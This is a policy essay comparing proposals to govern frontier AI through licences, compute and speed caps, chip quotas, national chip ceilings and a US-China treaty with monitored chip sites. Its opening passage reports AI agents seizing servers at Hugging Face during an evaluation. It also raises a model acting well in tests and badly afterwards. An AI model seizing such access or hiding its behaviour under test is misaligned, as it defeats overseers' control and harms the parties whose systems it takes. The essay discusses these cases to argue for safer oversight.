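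Staged testing works only if the tests are safe. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents took control of some servers at the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. A licence would therefore need strict conditions on where and how a developer tests its model. It would also need a wide safety margin, because a sufficiently capable model might behave well in the tests and badly afterwards.

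### Who gains, who leaves and what it reveals

Licensing can protect established companies from competition, since they can afford the lawyers and auditors, so there is reason to suspect a proposal for licences from a company that expects to get one. How serious the problem is depends mainly on the threshold. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and an application costs $500,000, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $5.6 million in computing, and the application would add 9%. At 10^21 FLOP, where Miotti and Wasil's treaty begins to regulate developers, the computing would cost about $560 and the application nearly 900 times as much. A high threshold mostly affects companies that can pay, while a very low one would drive out students and small laboratories unless the regulator kept the process very simple for them.

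Established companies might also gain too much influence over the regulator. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new government agency that is also required to encourage competition. Thinkable Review distrusts expert regulators who work closely with industry and would make developers legally liable for the harm they cause. Liability works well for something like the Hugging Face attack, where there is a victim to compensate and a company that can pay, but poorly for a disaster that causes far more damage than the company could pay for or leaves no court to hear the case.

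Other critics would regulate how people use AI models, not how developers build them. They argue that developers need freedom to experiment without burdensome licences, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises their case. Those who favour regulating models reply that this puts the paperwork on a few developers and spares everyone who uses their products. The Carnegie Endowment adds that rules on applications can be as onerous as rules on models, and are often much more so. Rules on applications would also come late for the dangers these treaties address, because a model that escapes its developer's control could cause harm before any customer uses it.

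Some licences might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that government restrictions on publishing models openly, or on offering online access to them, would be prior restraints, meaning that they block speech before it happens. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its parameters. A licence for the training run may therefore be easier to defend than a licence to publish the trained model.

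A developer that can't get a licence in one country may move to another with more lenient rules, as shipowners have long done when registering their vessels. OpenAI's staged plan would allow this, because national rules would come before the international agency. The certification plan by Trager and colleagues addresses the problem most directly, since the lenient country would lose trade and possibly its supply of chips. It should work well against a small country that hopes to profit from hosting data centres, but much less well against a large one that already has the chips. International inspection can also fail when a country refuses it. The news site Quartz raised this objection to OpenAI's proposal in 2023, recalling that North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and left the agency.

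Registers and applications also contain secrets. A list of chip sites would be useful to a spy or saboteur, and a training plan would be useful to a competitor. Some of this exposure is avoidable. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, applications could stay with the national regulator, and the international body would only need enough access to judge whether that regulator does its job. Koopmanschap and Barten note that proofs of training could also protect private data. Epoch AI found the largest sites using permits, company documents and satellite images, so their locations are not very secret. Armed forces would have more to lose from registration because they may own chips at sites that no outsider has found. A rival government would be unlikely to accept a register that left those sites out.

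## Caps on data-centre speed, chip production and national stocks

Licensing works best on developers who apply for a licence, while a limit on computing capacity can also restrain those who don't, because it restricts the machines they use. Researchers have published specific numbers for limits on data-centre speed, but only outlines of chip production quotas and almost nothing on ceilings for national stocks.

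### Aguirre's caps on training and running AI

Chapter 8 of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the computation that goes into any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed of any AI system. Aguirre expects these limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Unless governments set them quite low, he doesn't expect them to prevent human-level AI that could still do great damage, so he relies on licences and liability to address that risk.

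He chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than any developer had used by early 2025, and he would adjust it as researchers learn how capability grows with compute. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of late 2025 used half that much compute. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, developers would have reached the cap around the middle of 2026.

Under the definitions in Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes*, the total includes every computation that could have changed the output, such as data preparation, fine-tuning, and the training of any other model that supplied examples. If a developer uses 8×10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then 10^25 FLOP to train a small one that imitates it, the small model counts as 8.1×10^26 FLOP. This makes it much harder to evade the cap through distillation or fine-tuning.

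The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and it excludes trial models that people reject. A developer could therefore train fifty models with just under 10^27 FLOP each, keep the best and report only that one. The rule seems too generous, because training many models and choosing the best also uses compute to get a better model.

Aguirre's speed limit applies to running AI, not to training it. The 116-day minimum for a training run of 10^27 FLOP therefore holds only if governments also apply the limit to training clusters. Limiting the speed at which AI runs still matters because a faster system can do more work in a given time or operate as more cooperating copies.

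The speed limit equals the peak 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100s and applies to each AI system rather than each building. On a strict reading of Aguirre's definitions, a million chips could lawfully answer separate customers' questions, but copies of a model that used each other's results would count together toward the limit. An inspector would have to know which computations influenced which others. In practice, the limit restricts how chips are used, not how many a company or country can own.

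### Licences, liability and chips that need permission

Aguirre would base most other rules on a system's autonomy (its ability to carry out long tasks without much human oversight), generality (the breadth of its abilities) and intelligence (whether it matches human experts at the tasks it does best). A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Type of system | Before training | Before deployment |
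|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing low risk, with controls such as a permanent off switch |
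| Strong in all three and above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre would change liability law first, because new regulators take years to set up. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any company responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

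A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, unable to do much on its own, or reliably controllable. Staying at a tenth of each cap or less would also qualify and is easier to prove, which gives companies a reason to keep well below the limits. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large disasters and would let judges order a halt to dangerous work while governments prepare regulation.

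Hardware controls would make the caps harder to break. Under Aguirre's plan, each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages and be controlled by a "governor", by default the company that sold it. The governor could restrict which other chips the chip connects to, or permit a fixed amount of computing before a new permit is needed. It could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away, because the signal can't travel there and back faster than light.

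Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission of this kind. A permit for 10^24 FLOP would run out in under three hours on a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments that don't trust a single governor could, for example, require signatures from three of five governors, so that none could grant or block a permit alone.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, whereas Scher and colleagues consider existing chips too insecure to monitor reliably from a distance. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) help explain the disagreement in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They estimate that metering through a firmware update could be ready within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. By their estimates, sealed modules that monitor every instruction would resist tampering well but need several years of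 research. A first version might therefore work on companies that mostly obey the law, but probably not on a government willing to take its chips apart.

The United States would act first, asking companies that operate there or use chips made there to stop any run above the training cap, and warning other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't follow. Within about a year it would require registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP. It would then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips to create an international agency, which could lower the caps as algorithms improve or raise them if developers could show that doing so was safe.

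Aguirre concedes that the plan would resemble nationalising computing, because governments would control much of how people use computers, and that it would raise privacy objections. He replies that only a few large companies would face new duties, and that governments could collect usage figures without seeing models or data. He also thinks the plan is safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. It still requires the United States and China each to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

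### The slower limit in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* sets the same training cap but a speed limit one-tenth as high, according to figures collected by Koopmanschap and Barten. The H100 counts and times below are calculated as if chips ran at their full 8-bit speed.

| | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed banned above | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
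| Reporting or licensing starts at | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| H100s at the speed limit | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Time to reach the training cap at that speed | 116 days | 3.2 years |

Under *A Narrow Path*, reaching the cap would take more than six years at a more realistic half of peak speed. The lower thresholds are in the same proportion, so a cluster just under the plan's licensing speed would need 3.2 years at peak speed to reach the training total that requires a licence. A small operator therefore couldn't quickly train a large model unnoticed.

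These times assume the violator uses one site and keeps to the speed limit. Ten lawful sites working together could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, and a hundred could do it in 12. A chip cap would help by limiting how many such sites a party could fill.

The plan would also disrupt existing data centres. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 220 times the limit, so its owner would have to shut most of it down or divide it into separate blocks. If the treaty counted each block as a separate facility, engineers could reconnect the blocks later. If it counted the whole building, it would outlaw large sites that only serve chatbots.

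Aguirre's version spares those sites because it limits AI systems instead of buildings. It is harder to verify, though, because an inspector can estimate a building's computing speed from the chips inside it but needs detailed knowledge of the software to identify a single AI system. For an agreement between governments that distrust each other, the cruder limit on buildings is probably better, as long as it allows some large sites under close supervision.

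The forum post that introduced *A Narrow Path* also drew objections from readers. One thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres wouldn't easily stop algorithms from improving. The plan separately bans AIs from improving other AIs, but another reader thought this ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The plan's writers replied that the ban covered only systems found through mathematical optimisation, not software written by people. The reader pointed out that this would still include nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

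Another reader worried that a company would hesitate to shut down its own data centre in an emergency because of the cost. The reader suggested giving the shutdown switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly. This change is sensible and close to what Aguirre's governors would do.

### Quotas for chip factories

A speed limit on data centres leaves factories free to keep adding to the world's stock of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit production as well, to slow the growth of AI and give regulators time to test models and set up other controls. Their quota would work as follows:

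1. Governments agree which chips count, based on computing speed, memory speed or performance in standard tests.
2. An international agreement divides the permitted output among producing countries or blocs such as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU.
3. Each government licenses its own manufacturers to make a share.
4. Manufacturers record every batch of wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, and inspectors compare the records with factory output and shipments.

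A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could face fines, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software. Governments could revise the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't suggest a number for world output or any country's share.

The idea of capping chips comes partly from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need. A regulator can estimate how much morphine hospitals will use, but would have much more trouble estimating the legitimate need for AI chips, because buyers keep finding new uses for them and sales are growing fast.

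Another model is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinate production. Its members have often exceeded their quotas when prices made it worthwhile, and a shortage of AI chips would make cheating very profitable. However, the few advanced chip factories should be easier to monitor than oil wells.

The last precedent is the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less. Many of them idled their worst land and farmed the rest more intensively. Chipmakers could respond similarly to a quota on the number of chips by making each chip larger and faster. A quota measured in H100-equivalents would remove most of that incentive. The payments are also worth copying, because TSMC and its suppliers would lose much income under a quota and their governments would have little other reason to agree to one.

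Even a strict production quota would take years to have much effect. Chipmakers sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If production stayed at that level and chips lasted four years, the working stock would eventually settle at about 52 million, more than twice what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Holding the stock at 20 million would mean cutting output to 5 million a year. If owners responded to the shortage by keeping chips for eight years instead of four, the stock would climb to 40 million even at that lower output.

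Such a stock wouldn't prevent a forbidden training run, so the better argument for a quota is that it limits how many AI systems can run at once, which a training threshold doesn't do. A quota would also stop inspectors' workload from growing every year.

If manufacturers sold scarce chips to the highest bidder, however, the leading AI developers might outbid hospitals and universities, and the quota would then mostly reduce uses nobody wanted to restrict. Al Ramiah and colleagues partly address this with export controls that would limit how many chips each buyer could purchase. A treaty would probably need a similar rule for domestic sales.

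### How many proposals cap chips

Only two of the eight works that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a production cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a quota but give no number, and Scher and colleagues make their cap optional. Koopmanschap and Barten count seven works with a registry of chip locations. They leave out Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper describes a registry that would record where each chip is in use. If that registry counts, all eight works have one.

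The comparison lists no national ceiling or ratio between the United States and China for any of the eight proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest, with export controls under which an international body would help decide which buyers and countries could receive chips and how many. These controls would limit what a country buys from abroad but not the chips it makes for itself.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to national ceilings than these proposals do. It limited how many American AI chips a middle tier of countries could import. The rule was a unilateral export policy, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

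*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the rule would have hurt countries whose plans depended on more computing, such as India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which was on course to have the third-most data centres in the world by 2026. Few of these countries were leading AI developers, but CSIS considers that a poor reason to assume they need less computing. It would be an even weaker argument in a treaty that needed their consent.

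### Designing a national ceiling

Negotiators would need to agree on a unit before they could discuss the size of a cap. Under a cap on the number of chips, a country could more than double its computing power by replacing every H100 with a TPUv7. Inspectors could check a cap on megawatts against electricity records, but chips differ too much in efficiency for megawatts to be a reliable measure of computing power, as the New Carlisle and Colossus 2 data centres show.

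H100-equivalents are better, but the count depends on what qualifies as one operation. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the same precision, a B200 is only two to three times as fast as an H100. The tenfold difference probably comes from counting 16-bit operations on the older chip and 4-bit operations on the newer one. A country that could choose the precision for each chip could change its reported total severalfold.

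*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason for caution. A FuriosaAI chip is built around a different basic operation from the matrix multiplications GPUs do, and each FLOP on it gets more work out of the same amount of data. Al Ramiah and colleagues still prefer FLOP as the main measure, because measures of memory speed and the links between chips are complicated and vary too much.

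A reasonable compromise for a national ceiling would be to rate each type of chip on both arithmetic speed and memory speed, at a fixed precision, and count the higher rating. A technical committee could assign this value before the chip was sold, much as START I assigned values to missiles. Chip designers would then gain less from improving aspects of performance that the treaty didn't measure.

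With that kind of unit, a faster chip would count for more of the cap. A country at its limit would have to retire 230,000 H100s before adding 100,000 TPUv7s. It might still do so, because newer chips usually need less electricity for the same work.

Unequal starting stocks are a harder problem. If Epoch AI's national shares are applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States had about 14 million and China about 2 million. Negotiators could try several kinds of ceiling:

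- Freezing both stocks would preserve the seven-to-one American lead, which China would probably resent even more than Japan resented its naval ratio.
- An equal ceiling of 2 million would require American owners to give up about 12 million, or 86% of what they had.
- An equal ceiling of 14 million would cost the United States nothing at first, but would let China grow sevenfold, which American export controls are meant to prevent.
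- Ceilings that met at 5 million each would cost American owners 9 million and let China add 3 million.

The last option seems the easiest to defend as fair, but it would still mean destroying or idling expensive hardware, most of it owned by private companies. The American government would have to pay those companies or decide which could keep operating. China would also have to accept that a larger legal stock was worth more than the freedom to catch up by itself.

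No ceiling in this range would prevent a forbidden training run. A country running 2 million H100s at half of peak speed could perform 10^27 FLOP in about six days, so the agreement would also need a use limit. The ceiling could still reassure each government that its rival wasn't building a much larger fleet of chips during a pause, and limit how many copies of an AI either country could run if the agreement collapsed.

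Smaller countries would want room to expand their computing. The treaty could reserve part of the world's chip total for them, or guarantee them rented computing at monitored sites abroad. Rented computing would be easier to inspect, but a country that depended on it could lose access in a political dispute, so many would probably ask for chips of their own.

A treaty would also need a strict rule for retiring chips. If chips stopped counting toward the ceiling after a fixed number of years, owners could keep running the old ones while adding new ones, and the real stock would rise above the ceiling. Selling old chips abroad would only move them to another country's stock or to a buyer outside the treaty. It would be safer to count every old chip until inspectors certify its destruction, as Scher and colleagues would do with broken chips, and to let its replacement start running only then.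 Owners would lose some resale value and some computing time during replacement, but these losses would be small compared with those from the ceiling itself.

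## A training ban with chips gathered in monitored sites

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relies on monitoring how chips are used instead of capping how many a country owns. The parties would gather their chips at declared sites, where inspectors would check that nobody was using them for banned training.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Every member would have a veto. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, keep the chip registers and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, its director could immediately change a training threshold or the limit on unmonitored chips, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Miotti and Wasil's treaty did not give anyone such clear authority over its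 thresholds.

### What developers could train

Anyone could run training below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, but the technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, if no council member objected.

For a training run between those thresholds, a developer would submit its training code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it could start. The technical body could examine copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

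For these runs, developers could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unlisted method, they would have evidence of forbidden research, so the list would also help enforce the research ban.

This is close supervision of small projects. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $5,600. A university group with that budget might have to show its code to officials of two governments. Either government could also refuse runs in the other's country for reasons unrelated to safety. The developer's government could complain to the Executive Council, but the government that refused has a veto there. Fear of retaliation would probably prevent the worst abuses.

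A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments could not stop people from running them, but might be able to stop people from making them much more capable.

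The chip rules protect this lower limit less well. An owner could legally keep at most sixteen H100s unmonitored. These chips, worth $500,000, would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to reach the post-training limit of 10^23. The draft also doesn't make clear whether successive rounds of post-training on one model count together, so inspectors would have to watch for developers who split a large job into several small ones.

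### Moving the chips to declared sites

Each party would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-chip threshold and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had equipped them for monitoring. Owners of fewer than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to send their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. The American government could take chips from an unwilling owner under its power to acquire private property for public purposes, but it would have to pay for them.

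The parties would then register the type, number, location and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need the technical body's approval, and the party would have to give 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. Inspectors would also supervise and certify the destruction of old chips.

The 120-day deadline doesn't match the draft's appendix on finding chips, where Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest groups of chips to take two years. The table compares their timetable with the time each group would need to complete a banned training run at 8-bit precision and half of peak speed.

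| Size of group, in H100s | Expected registration | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Under 28 hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 28 hours to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Within two years | 117 days to two years |

In every row, an owner near the top of the range could finish a banned run before the authorities found the chips. This would do little harm at first, because the 10^24 threshold is well below the largest existing runs. A hidden group of 100 H100s would need about 160 years to match the largest runs of late 2025.

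The mismatch is still a legal problem, since many parties would be in breach on day 121. As an alternative, Scher and colleagues offer staged legal deadlines that start with the largest data centres. They warn that this would give governments more time to hide chips, but a deadline that everyone expects to miss seems worse.

Small groups of chips are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, though they accept that it might have to fall to 8.

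Some critics would instead raise the limit to about 64 H100s. That many chips would still need about 250 years to match the largest training runs of late 2025, and the authorities would have fewer owners to find. But the chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in six months, so the higher limit makes sense only with a higher training threshold, which would reduce the safety margin.

### Following new chips and checking their work

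Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factories that make its memory and logic until it was installed at a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit yearly production.

Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would need the consent of every council member. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because chips last only a few years, whereas a country that built its own factories and then left the agreement could supply itself for much longer. China would probably dislike this rule because the United States could keep blocking the machines that Chinese chipmakers want.

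At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training much more than inference.

The operator would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify. This rule would put the burden of proof on the operator and give chip owners a strong financial reason to help develop better monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to build chips with monitoring devices that could withstand a government cheating in secret. Until then, their proposal would rely mainly on people at the sites.

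Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. The two governments might not sign without this concession. However, a government could most easily hide banned training at these sites, and automated monitoring of today's chips is not yet secure.

### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. To preserve the two-year margin at that rate, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

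Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce the two-year margin to about 100 days.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or evade the thresholds;
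- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or let anyone in their territory do it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, could continue as long as it didn't advance general AI.

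The limits on chip research could also bar Chinese factories from catching up with TSMC, if the technical body treated catching up as an advance. China would probably want something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of foreign chips.

Enforcement would depend largely on keeping in touch with the people who can do this research. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in organisations with a high risk of violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 research staff, and think a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced models. Those groups seem small enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A small team working on an unusual approach with ordinary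 computers might escape notice.

The draft includes rewards for cooperation as well as penalties. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they had less reason to sell their knowledge. AI researchers earn much more, so a similar programme would cost more per person, though still little compared with the data centres.

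Critics worry that a government could abuse its power over researchers and computing. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon, since others would be weighing a certain loss of freedom against a speculative danger.

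### How the parts depend on each other

The training ban needs declared sites because inspectors can't enforce it on chips they haven't found. Without factory monitoring, manufacturers could deliver new chips to hidden sites as fast as inspectors registered the old ones. The 16-chip threshold protects the ban only while large training runs need a lot of computing, so the draft also restricts research. Inspectors who read training code at the sites would help detect forbidden research.

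One failure could therefore weaken several parts of the agreement. If somebody published a training method that needed much less compute, the technical body would have to lower both the training thresholds and the limit on unmonitored chips. The authorities would then have to search again, for groups of chips even smaller than the ones they had found hardest to locate.

### Why the chips keep running

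Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips running, partly to preserve existing AI services. Countries would also have a reason to join if only members could freely buy and use AI chips.

The drawback of gathering chips at declared sites is that breakout time there is very short. At half of peak speed, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 minutes and match the compute of the largest training run of late 2025 in a little over five days.

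A real breakout would take longer than five days because the government would first have to remove the inspectors, undo any restrictions on the connections between chips and prepare the training run. Matching a training run from late 2025 would only produce a model like those that already exist, and nobody knows how far those models are from superintelligence. Even so, other governments might have only weeks to respond, so the agreement depends on them being ready to act.

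A party that wanted to leave lawfully would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to disable its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking machines or send them abroad under the council's control. This is much stricter than Miotti and Wasil's treaty, under which a departing country keeps its chips and leaves after six months. But a government intent on building superintelligence would have little reason to give notice.

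Scher and colleagues mention three further optional safeguards. The United States and China could install switches to disable each other's chips, fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several parties, or keep important sites in third countries that could seize them. The switches would deal with a sudden breakout most directly. But in an unrelated crisis, a rival could also use them to shut down a country's hospitals and businesses that use AI, so both governments would probably resist them.

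### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. An appendix describes one possible path, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not as a recommendation:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They begin tracking chips and researching ways to verify limits.
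2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test methods for checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on the safety of superintelligence, and on problems such as unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.
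6. Governments put the solutions into practice and allow the safe development of superintelligence.

The first two stages would be easy to accept because they don't limit training or chips, but companies could therefore keep building more capable models and filling more data centres while the governments talked. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so spending a few years on the early stages would make the later search for chips much harder.

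Peter Barnett, one of the four people who wrote the agreement, suggests ways to limit that damage in *The Closing Window* (2026). He recommends that governments locate existing chips now and require that new ones work only if they report their location. He would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres. These steps would be useful against smuggling, for example, even if no agreement followed.

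MIRI's May 2026 summary describes a similar path and suggests that governments might take it after an alarming accident, or if the public strongly supports regulation or policymakers come to understand the danger better. An accident might produce agreement quickly but might also come too late.

### The earlier draft and the 2026 versions

MIRI published its first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in 2025 alongside Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It already had the same training thresholds as the November agreement and the same 16-chip threshold, which a footnote describes as twice the limit that the book called clearly safe. The November agreement changed much of the rest.

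| | Earlier draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, mostly deciding by majority | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | An international agency reviews them; 30 days of silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training methods | No approved list | Only methods on an approved list |
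| Short-notice inspections | Majority of the council | Consent of every council member |
| Chip production | Monitoring only | Monitoring, with an optional yearly limit |
| Restricted AI research | Any gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier AI, and all AI approaches beyond machine learning | Significant steps towards superintelligence, and work that undermines verification |

The narrower research ban is an improvement. Under the earlier wording, the agency could have restricted almost any useful advance in AI.

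The change in voting is more doubtful. The earlier draft would have let a majority of the council send inspectors to a suspected site in China or the United States, while the November agreement would let the suspected country veto the inspection. Scher and colleagues rely on the two powers' intelligence services to make up for this, and a veto would look suspicious. But suspicion would give other governments a weaker basis for sanctions than evidence would. The two powers would probably find the November version easier to sign, since neither would have to obey a vote by other countries.

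Scher and colleagues published a shorter conference version in July 2026. It keeps the same thresholds and 16-chip line, although models and training methods had advanced for almost a year. In a new passage, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a practical form of the prohibition that tens of thousands of people called for in late 2025. That prohibition would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

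### Plan A: a slowdown instead of a halt

The main rival design is Plan A, from *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the plan as an arms control deal under which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners.

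AI would keep changing the economy during this decade. According to the forum essay *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth roughly doubles every year in the scenario, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo's colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Both men commented on earlier versions of the MIRI draft and agree with it that the two powers need a deal. They disagree with it mostly about how to use the time the deal provides.

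Supporters of Plan A object that the MIRI agreement has no exit plan. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its articles on amendment and withdrawal contain no test for lifting the ban. In the main text, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: a research field with years of success in solving problems of alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend), agreement that the field's methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring.

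Researchers may find it hard to build that record of success if nobody can train more advanced models to test their methods on. Defenders of the agreement reply that the council could permit such experiments if someone made a good case for them, and that detailed exit conditions written today would be guesses. The first reply is partly right, because the draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations. But nobody would have to grant them, and either government could refuse.

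The length of the halt is also in dispute. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk considerably but might not be enough, and they point out that leaders could shorten a long halt if alignment work went well.

Critics reply that a government might leave the agreement during such a long period, and the race would then resume with less time to prepare. If the parties destroyed most of their chips at the start, that race would be slower. This is a good argument against keeping the chips in use, but destroying them would make the agreement far more expensive from the first day.

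The deepest disagreement is over using advanced AI for safety research. Critics of a complete halt would let developers build more capable models, as long as they could still control them, and use those models to speed up alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level AIs might not be able to solve alignment problems, while more capable ones might be too dangerous to use. Much depends on whether an AI can be both capable enough to help and safe enough to control. Neither side can yet show whether this is possible, which seems a good reason to allow small, closely supervised experiments before relying on Plan A's approach.

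The research ban could also slow safety work, because many methods for making an AI more obedient also make it more useful. The subtitle of the Planned Obsolescence essay suggests an alternative: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If developers opened their research to inspection, governments could look for dangerous work without banning whole fields in advance. But with wide disclosure, outsiders would also learn the efficient training methods that make small groups of chips dangerous.

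Other critics reject both plans. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Neither plan depends on extinction being inevitable, since even a modest chance of it could justify a halt or a slowdown. But somebody who puts the chance near zero would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of either plan.

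### Dependence on today's way of building AI

Scher and colleagues concede that their design depends on advanced AI needing a lot of computing power to train. If researchers found an approach that needed few chips, inspectors could monitor every large data centre and still miss training that used it. The research restrictions would cover such an approach if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but the technical body would first have to recognise it.

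The design also relies on existing models being too weak to cause a catastrophe or greatly speed up AI research. Barnett explains that a developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model that can do either, but anyone with a copy could run it on just a few. A permitted group of 16 H100s has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest openly released models, which take up around one terabyte.

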